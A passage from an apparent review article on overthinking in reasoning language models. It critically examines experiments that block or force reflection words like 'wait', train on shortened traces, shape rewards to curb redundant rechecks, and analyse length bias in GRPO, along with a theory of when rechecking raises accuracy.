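| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 73.3% | 78.0% → 61.3% | −18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% → 94.5% | 77.3% → 72.7% | 74.6% → 60.0% | −15% |
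| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% → 95.5% | 70.0% → 65.3% | 70.0% → 56.7% | −32% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 71.5% → 72.0% | 39.3% → 30.7% | 44.7% → 33.3% | −38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0% → 72.0% | 34.7% → 26.7% | 40.0% → 31.3% | −40% |

The first three models wrote less and stayed about as accurate. Their small gains and losses on the AIME mean little, because 2 points is three of 150 attempts. The other five lost 9 to 17 points on the 2025 AIME. These losses are too large to attribute to chance, although Qwen3-14B's may be overstated because its score without blocking was unusually high, well above that of the larger Qwen3-32B.

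Wang and colleagues classify the first three models as trained with reinforcement learning and the rest as distilled. They suggest that distilled models, which learn by imitation, depend more on the structure of their training examples, including these words. The distilled models are also mostly smaller, but size can't be the whole explanation, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-14B both have 14 billion parameters.

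Results from Hwang and colleagues partly fit this explanation. They blocked the words most associated with wrong answers and averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH problems. For the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, those words were "wait", "alternatively", "but", "in" and "if", and blocking them lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 77.3%. A word can therefore be more common in wrong traces and still be useful, perhaps because the model writes it when it needs to recover from a mistake. QwQ-32B lost 4.6 points, but its blocked words were "this", "if", "in", "the" and "alternatively", so its loss is weak evidence about reflection markers.

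The NoWait list has the same weakness. In one printed trace, the visual reasoning model QvQ-72B describes a video about a pendulum. Because it can't write "any", "another" or "other", it switches to Chinese for the first two and Spanish for the third. Blocking shortens this trace from 2,119 tokens to 445, and the final answer is still correct. But in the shorter trace, the model never works out what happens to the pendulum's energy, which is what it was asked. It may have guessed the answer or known it without the trace.

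### The Kyoto experiments

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng of Kyoto University blocked the markers to study their effect, not to save tokens (*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, 2026). They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four sets of questions. In one condition, they blocked about 30 words during generation. For a word of several tokens, they blocked only the last token, after the model had written the others. In another condition, they left the token probabilities unchanged and asked the model to use formal language and avoid the words.

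They also ran two controls, one blocking randomly chosen words and the other blocking words about as frequent as the markers. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy on its first attempt.

| Condition | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| Markers blocked | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
| Random words blocked | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |
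| Equally frequent words blocked | 64.9% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 88.4% |
| Model asked to avoid markers | 61.6% | 32.7% | 23.3% | 87.7% |

Blocking the markers helped on three of the four test sets. The gain on the AIME was only about three more correct answers in 150 attempts, but the other two test sets where scores rose contain thousands of questions. The 1.5B model gained 0.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 1.2 on MMLU-Pro, but lost 5.0 on the AIME and 3.0 on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues conclude that the markers are not always necessary. They argue that the effect is specific to markers, because blocking other words gave worse results.

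The second conclusion is weaker. The random words include "value", "total", "result" and "first", which are hard to avoid in mathematics, so blocking them may do more damage than blocking typical words. Blocking equally frequent words also improved the 7B model on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, though by less. The list of markers includes "I", "we", "let", "case", "consider" and "assume", so the experiment mixes the effect of losing "wait" with the effect of having to write impersonally.

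Yu and colleagues also counted how many problems a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. With markers blocked, the 7B model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 48.1% to 58.8%, or about three more problems out of 30. Asking the 1.5B model to avoid markers raised its score on BIG-Bench Hard from 64.5% to 81.3%. The second gain is harder to interpret because many BIG-Bench Hard questions have only a few possible answers, so a model can score higher just by varying its guesses.

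### The effect of the token limit

Both Kyoto models had to finish within 4,096 tokens. That is a tight limit for the AIME, where R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 7,755 tokens in Wang and colleagues' tests. A response that runs out of tokens usually contains no answer, so blocking could raise accuracy just by helping more responses finish. The 1.5B model scored only 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would give about 10%, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer.

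In the NoWait table, blocking lowered the 7B model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 34.7% to 26.7% with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Compared with the Kyoto results, which used a smaller limit, accuracy was 13 points higher without blocking but only 3 points higher with it. The comparison is rough because the word lists and prompts differed, but it suggests that the 7B model's small gain from blocking in the Kyoto results depended on the limit. The limit doesn't explain everything, since the 1.5B model did worse on the AIME with markers blocked even at 4,096 tokens.

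GSM8K is a fairer test because its problems are easy, so responses are short and few should reach the limit. Blocking markers lowered the 7B model's score by 1.7 points and the 1.5B model's by 3.0. Blocking the control words lowered the scores more, by about 2.4 to 2.8 points and 4.0 to 4.2 points respectively. The markers therefore helped somewhat on GSM8K, but apparently no more than ordinary words.

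Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, blocked a shorter list of words in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "okay", "alternatively", "maybe", "but" and "however". With a limit of 8,192 tokens, average token use over six sets of mathematics problems fell by 30.6%, and accuracy hardly changed, from 43.9% to 44.0%. Accuracy rose on two sets and fell on four, including both years of the AIME.

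In their error analysis, failures caused by excessive reflection or by running out of tokens fell from 86% to 37%. Accuracy stayed about the same, though it should have risen sharply if those responses had only needed room to finish. So either most of them now ended in a wrong answer, or blocking caused nearly as many new errors as it prevented.

### Checking without the markers

The Kyoto researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini judge whether the model checked or reconsidered its reasoning in each response. The 7B model still did so in many responses when it couldn't write the markers. On GSM8K, almost all of its responses that contained a check when the markers were allowed still contained one. In one GSM8K response, the model writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", rereads the problem and changes its answer from 170 to 350.

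Asking the 7B model to avoid the markers, by contrast, eliminated checks from many GSM8K responses that had contained them. But on MMLU-Pro, the same request sometimes made "wait" more frequent. A count of markers is therefore a poor measure of how much a model checks its work. One language model made all the judgments about checking, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced some bias.

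Blocking may still reduce the number of checks. Wang and colleagues show two traces in which Qwen3-32B solves a pair of equations. In the normal trace, it does essentially the same algebra five times. With the markers blocked, it solves the equations and quickly tests the solution in both equations. In this one example, the second trace leaves out most of the repetition but keeps the check that could have found an error.

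### Forcing the model to continue

Early in 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the opposite intervention in a method called s1. They trained a model on about 1,000 reasoning traces. When the model was about to end its trace, a program added "Wait" to make it continue. They reported that this improved accuracy, and it became a well-known way to make a model think for longer.

*CyclicReflex* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later tried this with three distilled models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four mathematics test sets. Accuracy fell in eight of the twelve cases and rose by at most 4 points in the other four. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from 43% to 33% on the 2024 AIME and from 81% to 85% on AMC 2023. The 1.5B model fell the most, from 63% to 45% on AMC 2023.

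These tests had a limit of 8,192 tokens. A forced continuation can lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, or it can use up the tokens the model needed to state its answer. The scores don't distinguish between these failures, so they don't show that s1 would fail with a higher limit. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, also made models continue with words such as "wait" and "so", and found that accuracy rose steadily as they allowed more tokens.

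A single "wait" can also lead to others. Ding and colleagues inserted one into each of 100 responses that contained none, and the probability of another "wait" over the next 20 tokens was about 100 times as high as before. That probability was presumably tiny to begin with, since the responses never used the word, so it may still have been small. Ding and colleagues did not report whether the insertion changed any answers.

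### Raising and lowering the frequency of markers

Fan and colleagues argue that both too few and too many markers can harm reasoning. Their method, CyclicReflex, alternately encourages and discourages words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". At token *t*, it adds this amount to their logits:

δ(t) = A × |4 × ((t − C/4) mod C) / C − 2| − A

A sets the strength of the adjustment, and C sets the length of its cycle in tokens. The adjustment starts at 0, rises to +A a quarter of the way through the cycle, falls to −A at three quarters, and returns to 0 at the end. With A = 5 and C = 600, it multiplies the odds of a marker by about 148 at token 150, has no effect at token 300, and divides the odds by about 148 at token 450.

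The table gives the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under each method. "Constant penalty" applies the underthinking research's penalty on switching words to the same markers.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86% | 43% | 31% | 81% |
| "Wait" added at the end (s1) | 83% | 33% | 33% | 85% |
| Constant penalty | 87% | 43% | 30% | 85% |
| Random adjustment | 82% | 41% | 30% | 79% |
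| CyclicReflex | 89% | 50% | 37% | 90% |

CyclicReflex hardly changed response length, so any benefit comes from where the markers appear rather than from shorter responses. It also beat the normal method on all four test sets with the other two distilled models.

The size of the gains is doubtful, because Fan and colleagues searched for the best values of A and C on each benchmark. On the AIME, the gains are only one to three problems, which choosing the best of many settings could produce by chance. They tuned the constant penalty in a similar way, though, and CyclicReflex still did better in all twelve comparisons, so some of the advantage may be real.

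The token limit matters here too. Qwen3-8B scored 37% on the 2024 AIME in these experiments and 77% in the NoWait tests, which allowed four times as many tokens. The prompts may also have differed, but CyclicReflex might help much less if the model had enough tokens to finish.

In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a problem about seating people in a circle, the 7B model normally writes "Wait, no", reconsiders what fixing one seat means, and reaches the right answer. Under the constant penalty, it writes "Now, I need to find one person" at the same point and gets the problem wrong. Fan and colleagues also gave the model its own wrong traces on 50 problems and had it answer again. It corrected itself most often with CyclicReflex and much less often with the constant penalty. Discouraging markers may therefore do the most harm when the trace already contains an error.

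### Activity inside the model

Other evidence comes from the model's hidden states. Qian and colleagues compared the hidden state at each token in a trace with the one the model produces when it reads the correct answer. They estimated the *mutual information* between the two, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The values were fairly low and steady for most tokens but peaked sharply at up to 5% of them. The words most often associated with the peaks included "so", "hmm", "wait" and "therefore". The peaks were weaker in models without reasoning training.

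Qian and colleagues take this as evidence that such words are especially important to the reasoning. But they measured the model's state just before it writes "wait", so the information can't come from having written the word. The model may write "wait" when it has just computed something relevant to the answer, in which case the word would be a label for that earlier computation.

They also prove that the limits on a model's error rate fall as its hidden states together carry more information about the answer. The proof counts only the information each state adds to the earlier ones, but the experiment measures each state separately. A peak could repeat information from earlier states, so the proof doesn't show that peaks improve the answer.

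The analysis may also leave out most rechecks. Traces averaged between 490 and 512 tokens in all six models, which suggests that the researchers stopped each trace at 512 tokens. Many traces would not have reached a candidate answer to recheck by then.

Finally, they blocked the words associated with the peaks. Accuracy fell substantially, while blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect. This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' result, but the words at the peaks include "so" and "therefore", which connect steps and don't signal doubt. But those two words are unlikely to explain the whole loss. When Hwang and colleagues blocked both in QwQ-32B, along with "I", "first" and "now", accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

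## Training on shortened traces

If a kind of text is useless, a model trained without it should do just as well. Researchers test this by removing the text from example traces, training a model on the rest, and comparing it with a model trained on the full traces. The usual method is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate the examples by raising the probability of each token in them. The retrained model can adapt to working without the text, unlike a model that has a word blocked or a step deleted.

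A passage that doesn't help a model answer the current question can still be useful as training data. Similarly, a second solution in a textbook doesn't change the answer to the exercise, but a student who reads it may do better on the next one.

### Cutting traces at the first to the sixth answer

Kang and colleagues had found that rechecks rarely change the answer, which suggests that a model might learn just as much from traces without them. They tested this with two sets of solutions to mathematics problems, one from DeepSeek-R1 and one from Qwen3-8B. They kept traces that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times, then cut each one at one of its first six candidate answers. The model that had written the trace then added a final answer so that the example didn't end abruptly.

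Training a model on reasoning that ends abruptly can hurt its performance more than training it on no reasoning. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a model learned from another model's traces to operate websites. It completed 41.5% of its tasks after training on the full reasoning, 33.6% after training with no reasoning, and 26.8% to 31.0% after training on reasoning cut off at a fixed number of characters.

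Traces with more rechecks are longer, and the extra training text alone could improve results. Kang and colleagues therefore dropped questions until each of the six sets contained 28 million tokens. The first-answer set had 6,754 questions, with about 4,100 tokens each, and the sixth-answer set had 3,405, with about 8,200 each.

The study trained two ordinary language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. With Qwen3-8B's traces, training on the sixth-answer set gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the first-answer set, even though the sixth-answer set had half as many questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and rechecks for only 0.3.

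The models trained on the sixth-answer set wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens after their first answer, but about the same number before it. Their first attempts were better without being longer. The models learned something from the rechecks in the training data, but gained very little from writing their own.

Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while rechecks contributed only 0.1 and 0.3 points to the improvement.

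### Different methods or more worked solutions

Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more rechecks show the model a wider range of approaches to each problem, which helps it with new problems. The benefit could instead come from seeing more worked solutions per problem, whether or not they use new methods. This explanation has some support from the earlier finding by Chen, Xu and colleagues that a second solution often repeats the strategy of the first.

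One test of the rival explanation would be to train a model on several separate traces per question, each cut at the first answer, with the same total number of tokens as the sixth-answer set. If it did as well as the model trained on the sixth-answer set, the benefit would come from seeing several solutions, and the checking would be unnecessary. Another test would compare repeated solutions that use one method with solutions that use several. Kang and colleagues report neither test.

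The choice of questions may matter too. Models tend to recheck more on easy problems, so requiring more than six correct candidates probably selected easy ones. The model may have had little left to learn from the extra questions in the first-answer set. With harder questions, training on more problems might have helped more than training on more rechecks.

### Corrective rechecks in the training data

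If models learn to correct mistakes by training on rechecks, corrective rechecks should help the most. Kang and colleagues collected about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written one trace with a corrective recheck and another in which every candidate answer was right. They built five training sets, using the corrective trace for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the problems.

The share made no difference. Accuracy ranged from 25.6% to 27.3% for the Llama model and from 43.1% to 44.8% for the Qwen model, with no trend in either. The chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%. (The variation of 1.7 points between sets also suggests that the 4.05-point difference in the main experiment was not just chance.)

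However, a corrective trace also contains a wrong solution, which fine-tuning trains the model to write. The model may learn both to make more mistakes and to correct them, and the two effects could cancel out.

Corrections may matter more on other kinds of problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which problems with many paths to search required training traces with more backtracking. But *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) cites work in which adding review steps to the training data lowered performance, and notes that researchers still don't fully understand what makes training on long traces effective.

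### Retraining models that already reason

In 2024, Chen, Xu and colleagues retrained QwQ-32B-Preview, which was already a reasoning model, unlike the ordinary models that Kang and colleagues taught to reason. They had it write ten responses to each training problem, discarded the wrong ones and made shortened versions of the rest. They then trained it with SimPO, which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the other. The preferred response was a short one, and the other was the longest of the ten.

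The table gives the results on MATH500 for different kinds of preferred response.

| Preferred response | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Shortest complete response | 92.4% | 1,872 |
| First correct solution and one recheck | 92.8% | 1,331 |
| Solutions that add a new strategy | 91.8% | 1,286 |
| First correct solution only | 91.0% | 1,016 |

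Keeping one recheck preserved nearly all of the accuracy and saved 44.7% of the tokens. The paper's text gives 48.6%, but that is the saving on the easier ASDIV problems. Without the recheck, the model solved ten fewer problems out of 500 than the original, though some of that loss may be due to chance. With one recheck, the model also did about as well as the original on elementary-school problems and graduate-level science questions, and it solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 14 for the original.

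These results are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues if rechecks help a model learn to reason but become less necessary once it has learned. The two studies used different models and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues also retrained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on shortened versions of 300 of its own traces on MATH problems. They removed the half of the steps with the lowest True-Thinking Scores, which measure how much altering a step changes the model's probability of giving its answer.

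Accuracy on new MATH problems stayed at 88%, while the average length fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. The paper reports a 66% reduction, probably because 488 is about two thirds of 732. Training the model on its own deliberately concise answers gave a similar length, 496 tokens, but lowered accuracy to 79%. So it seems to matter which content is removed, although a comparison with randomly removed steps would be more informative.

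On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and length fell by a fifth. It's unclear how much of the accuracy gain comes from better reasoning. The starting score was low for grade-school problems; the much smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 91% on them in the Kyoto experiments. The original model may have lost marks for other reasons, such as the format of its answers. The traces were also already short, so the trial is weak evidence about traces of 10,000 tokens or more.

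### Removing checks or calculations

In *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) removed checking steps and calculation steps separately. They started with a public collection of about 17,000 reasoning traces. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to separate the reasoning steps from linking phrases and map how the steps depended on each other. They retrained two distilled reasoning models on different versions of the traces. The table gives average accuracy and response length over five test sets, four of them in mathematics.

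| Training traces | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.7%, 4,556 tokens | 57.0%, 4,344 tokens |
| All checks removed | 62.9%, 4,295 tokens | 63.0%, 3,931 tokens |
| All calculations and similar steps removed | 38.1%, 1,682 tokens | 41.5%, 777 tokens |

Removing the checks from the training data raised accuracy by 5.2 and 6.0 points, and removing the calculations lowered it by 19.6 and 15.5 points. But the researchers did not match the amount of text removed. Training without the calculations shortened responses by 63% and 82%, compared with 6% and 10% for training without the checks. Removing the calculations probably took out much more text, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

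The gain from removing checks is also less certain than it looks. More than half of the Llama model's improvement came from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, each model gained about 3 points. None of the three levels of partial removal that the researchers tried raised the Llama model's average. It is safer to conclude that removing the checks from the training data did not hurt these models. They may still have written many checks, since they had learned to do so before the retraining.

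In another condition, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues kept the checks but removed the linking phrases in them, such as "Now I need to check". Average accuracy fell to between 30% and 32%. A fault in how the model wrote its answers, or in how the researchers scored them, seems a more likely cause than the loss of the phrases themselves. The Llama model still scored 81.3% on MATH500, but only 32.0% on the much easier GSM8K and 2.5% on AMC 2023.

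Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMOPro*, removed only some of the checks, and trained an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet divided traces into steps that advance the solution, checks, second methods and error corrections. Steps that advance the solution made up 60% to 71% of the tokens in three collections of traces, and the researchers kept all of them. They scored every other step by

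importance = ln(perplexity of the answer without the step / perplexity with it)

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A step has a high score if removing it raises the perplexity of the correct answer. The steps with the lowest scores were removed.

This removed only about 4% of the text in S1K, a collection of 1,000 traces. The table compares a model trained on the shortened traces with two others.

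| Training traces | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 37.9% | 80.9% | 60.7% |
| Lowest-scoring checks, second methods and corrections removed | 42.1% | 83.1% | 61.6% |
| Same kinds of step removed at random | 36.7% | 81.3% | 58.1% |

The score therefore seems to identify steps that the model is better off not learning from. Accuracy also rose on every test with the other two collections. But when Xiao and colleagues varied how many steps they removed from one of these two, accuracy on the AIME was highest with 20% to 30% of the eligible steps removed and fell when they removed more. This fits Kang and colleagues' result, since an ordinary model apparently learns something from many checks even if some are worthless.

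Responses on the AIME were 29% shorter with the 4% cut than with complete traces, and 28% shorter with random removal. Much of this shortening may come from a difference between training runs, because the researchers downloaded the model trained on complete traces and trained the other two themselves. Comparing the two models they trained avoids this problem, and scored removal still beats random removal by 5.4 points on the AIME.

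Traces shortened for training must still derive their answers. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared training traces that a model wrote with and without seeing the correct answer. Showing the writing model the answer lowered the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 16.2 points. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the correct answer early instead of working it out.

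### Rewarding and penalizing parts of a trace

Reinforcement learning can also discourage unnecessary text without anyone editing the traces. In the method used for DeepSeek-R1, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If a model finds the right answer, keeps checking and ends with a wrong one, training discourages the correct solution along with the later mistake.

In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues instead divide each trace at its candidate answers. Their method, DASH, rewards a segment that leads to a right candidate and penalizes one that leads to a wrong candidate. To discourage repeated confirmation, it multiplies the reward for a right segment by

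d = max(γ^k, γ_min)

Here k is the number of correct segments immediately before the current one, γ is a number below 1, and γ_min keeps the reward from disappearing. With γ = 0.5 and a low enough γ_min, the first correct segment gets the full reward, the next gets half, and the one after that gets a quarter. An incorrect segment resets k to 0, so a correction earns the full reward again.

A 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model averaged 59.45% accuracy on four sets of difficult problems when trained with DASH, and 58.13% when trained by the same method without it. Responses stayed the same length, but phrases that announce a change of approach became 41% less frequent.

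However, accuracy on the 2025 AIME was lower with DASH (47.5%) than without it (50.3%). The paper's conclusion nevertheless claims the best result on this test. On the easier MATH-500, the trained model scored 1.7 points below the original. In a related version of the method, giving the full reward for every confirmation lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 56.8%. The difference is small, but it gives no sign that discouraging repeated confirmation reduces accuracy.

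SLAT, the method by Yao and colleagues that penalizes highly predictable text, does shorten responses. For a correct trace, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.001 × C

C is the number of highly predictable seven-token windows. If every window in a 100-token passage of copied text is highly predictable, the passage adds 94 to C and lowers the reward from 1 to 0.906. Traces with wrong answers receive no penalty, so the model can't raise its reward by shortening them.

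SLAT halved the length of a distilled model's responses without lowering its average accuracy, though accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 53.8% to 52.9%. L1-Max, which controls total length instead of targeting predictable text, produced even shorter responses, but its average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than SLAT's.

That comparison may hide some of the accuracy lost to trimming. The model trained with SLAT had more practice on mathematics problems than the original, which could have offset a loss. Yao and colleagues made a fairer comparison with Qwen3-14B, which they trained by reinforcement learning both with and without SLAT. Adding SLAT reduced the average response from 5,024 tokens to 2,677 and average accuracy from 60.9% to 60.6%. Accuracy rose 2.8 points on AMC 2023 but fell 1.5 points on each year of the AIME, so the loss may be concentrated on the hardest problems.

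## Theory: why training leaves extra text and when a recheck pays

Zhai and colleagues argue that any reward that ignores length, such as the one used for DeepSeek-R1, makes overthinking the best possible behavior. Their theorem is false as stated, but part of the reasoning behind it holds.

### A model of advancing, idling and stopping

In their model, a problem requires K successful advances. At each step of a trace, the language model can do one of three things. It can try to advance, which succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier attempts. It can idle, which means writing text that makes no progress. Or it can stop and answer. The answer is right if at least K advances have succeeded. Training maximizes

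J = P(at least K successes) − λ × E[T]

Here E[T] is the average number of steps and λ is the penalty per step. A reward that ignores length has λ = 0. By the theorem, no policy (a rule for choosing the next step) with a finite average length is optimal under such a reward. Zhai and colleagues conclude that overthinking follows from the reward alone, whatever the training algorithm, base model or data, and that distilled models inherit it from their teachers.

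A simple policy contradicts the theorem. Suppose that K = 1 and p = 1/2, and the model advances until it succeeds, then stops. It always succeeds, and needs two attempts on average (1/p). No policy can succeed more often, so this one is optimal, and its average length is finite.

The proof wrongly assumes that, for a given number of attempts M, the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, so that all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^M. But if the model stops when it succeeds, M depends on the results. If it stopped after three attempts, the first two failed and the third succeeded, so the chance that all three failed is 0, not the 1/8 that the formula gives for p = 1/2.

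The proof itself constructs a counterexample. To show that any finite policy can be improved, it defines a new policy that follows the original but keeps advancing whenever the original would have stopped too early. The new policy always succeeds, and it is also finite because it adds at most K/p attempts on average.

### What survives of the theorem

The theorem would hold if the model could never tell whether an attempt had succeeded. With K = 1 and p = 1/2, it would be right 50% of the time after one attempt, 75% after two and 99.9% after ten. Another attempt would always help a little. (The only optimal policy would then be never to stop, and so never to answer, although the formula still counts this as a success.)

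Real models are somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues' probes could often predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer was right, and *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) argues that models can detect when to stop but that the usual sampling methods obscure this. Continuing can therefore help a model only when it is uncertain of its answer.

It also remains true that a reward that ignores length gives the model no reason to drop idle steps. If the model in the example succeeds, idles for ten steps and then stops, it gets the same reward as it would without the idling. But such a reward gives it no reason to add idle steps either, so the theorem wouldn't explain idle text even if it were true. A limit on response length gives the model some reason to avoid idling, because idle text uses up tokens it may need.

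A length penalty can remove useful work as well as padding when a model can't recognize success. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 0.01. The model that can recognize success drops its idle steps and otherwise behaves as before, since each attempt has a 50% chance of success. For the model that can't, the sixth attempt raises the chance of success by 1.6 percentage points and the seventh by only 0.8, so it stops after six, leaving a 1.6% error rate.

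### How unrewarded text can spread

A reward that doesn't depend on length doesn't explain why R1-Zero's responses grew during training. DeepSeek trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives each attempt at a question an advantage based on how its reward compares with the group's average. Because these advantages add up to zero, text that is equally common in right and wrong attempts is encouraged about as much as it is discouraged. Text should spread mainly if it is more common in the right attempts.

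Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, found such a difference after training Qwen3-4B-Base in the same way as R1-Zero. Among attempts at the same question, successful ones repeated their final answer more often than unsuccessful ones. Because GRPO scores whole attempts, it rewards these repetitions along with the solution. During training, words associated with checking became more frequent both before and after the first correct answer.

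The repetitions may not have caused the success, since a model may restate an answer more often when it is confident, but the correlation is enough for the feedback loop. To weaken it, Wei and colleagues gave the model a second version of each successful attempt that ended soon after the first correct answer, and ranked this shorter version above the original. They report shorter traces with similar accuracy in mathematics, science and programming.

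The same kind of training can also shorten responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shortened the average response to almost nothing, as the model learned to answer audio questions with hardly any reasoning. So, contrary to the claim by Zhai and colleagues, a reward that ignores length produces long traces only for some tasks and starting models.

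### A bias towards long wrong answers

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* traces some of the growth to a detail of GRPO. The method averages the training signal over the tokens of each response, so a token in response i has the weight

A_i / |o_i|

A_i is the response's advantage and |o_i| is its length in tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.002 in a 500-token answer and −0.0002 in a 5,000-token answer. Training discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as strongly, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Right answers have a positive advantage, so the effect reverses and favors short ones.

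The paper found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, even though PPO's formula does not include it. It then removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards from GRPO, and called the result Dr. GRPO. In training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, responses grew at first under both methods, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO.

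Because the paper removed both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from dividing by length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested division by the standard deviation alone on a number puzzle and found that it made responses grow faster and stay longer. Training only on responses with negative advantages reproduced the growth, while training only on those with positive advantages did not. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that including wrong responses in training led to longer outputs. Learning from failures may therefore lengthen responses in more than one way.

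Researchers also disagree about how large the length bias is. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong responses roughly balance, but is stronger in GSPO, a related method.

The bias is a poor explanation for most of the redundancy measured in this field's experiments, because those measurements come largely from traces with right answers, which the bias should make shorter. The bias better fits Marjanović and colleagues' finding that R1's wrong traces are much longer than its right ones. Habits that a model learns from its failures could carry over to its successes, but these experiments don't test that.

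### When a recheck raises accuracy

Zhai and colleagues' model counts verification as idling, so it has no place for a recheck that corrects a mistake or introduces one. A separate calculation covers both. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the chance that a recheck corrects a wrong answer, and *s* the chance that it spoils a right one. Rechecking every answer changes accuracy by

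(1 − a)c − as

The first term is the share of all answers that the recheck corrects, and the second is the share that it changes from right to wrong. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this accounting is exact and requires no assumption about how models reason.

Suppose 80% of first answers are right and a recheck corrects 10% of the wrong ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 questions.

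| Chance of spoiling a right answer (s) | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | +2.0 points |
| 0.01 | 20 | 8 | +1.2 points |
| 0.025 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 40 | −2.0 points |
| 0.10 | 20 | 80 | −6.0 points |

The rates in the second row are close to those measured for reflection in *REIN*. Even in that row, the gain from rechecking would disappear if the chance of changing a right answer to a wrong one rose from 1% to 2.5%.

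A recheck helps only if

c > s × a / (1 − a)

The factor a / (1 − a) is 4 when 80% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. A recheck with c = 0.1 and s = 0.01 would therefore lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 95% by about half a point, because so few errors are left to correct. However, s may also be lower on easy questions, where first answers are nearly always right, so rates measured on one test don't necessarily apply to another.

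Accuracy before and after rechecking is not enough to work out *c* and *s*. In an earlier experiment that Reitich cites as an example, GPT-4's score on 200 grade-school problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its answers. GPT-4 could have spoiled eight right answers and corrected none, or spoiled 17 and corrected all nine of its errors.

### Choosing what to recheck, and how often

If a model can identify which of its answers are doubtful, rechecking only those can improve accuracy more than rechecking everything. Suppose the 1,000 questions are 600 that the model always gets right and 400 that it gets right half the time. With c = 0.1 and s = 0.01, rechecking all of them corrects 20 answers and spoils eight. Rechecking only the doubtful 400 still corrects 20 but spoils only two, which raises the gain from 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

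The saving in tokens is larger. If a recheck takes 500 tokens, rechecking everything uses about 42,000 tokens for each additional right answer, while rechecking only the doubtful answers uses about 11,000. A reward that doesn't depend on length doesn't reflect this difference, so training favors any recheck that raises accuracy on average, no matter how small the gain or how many tokens it uses.

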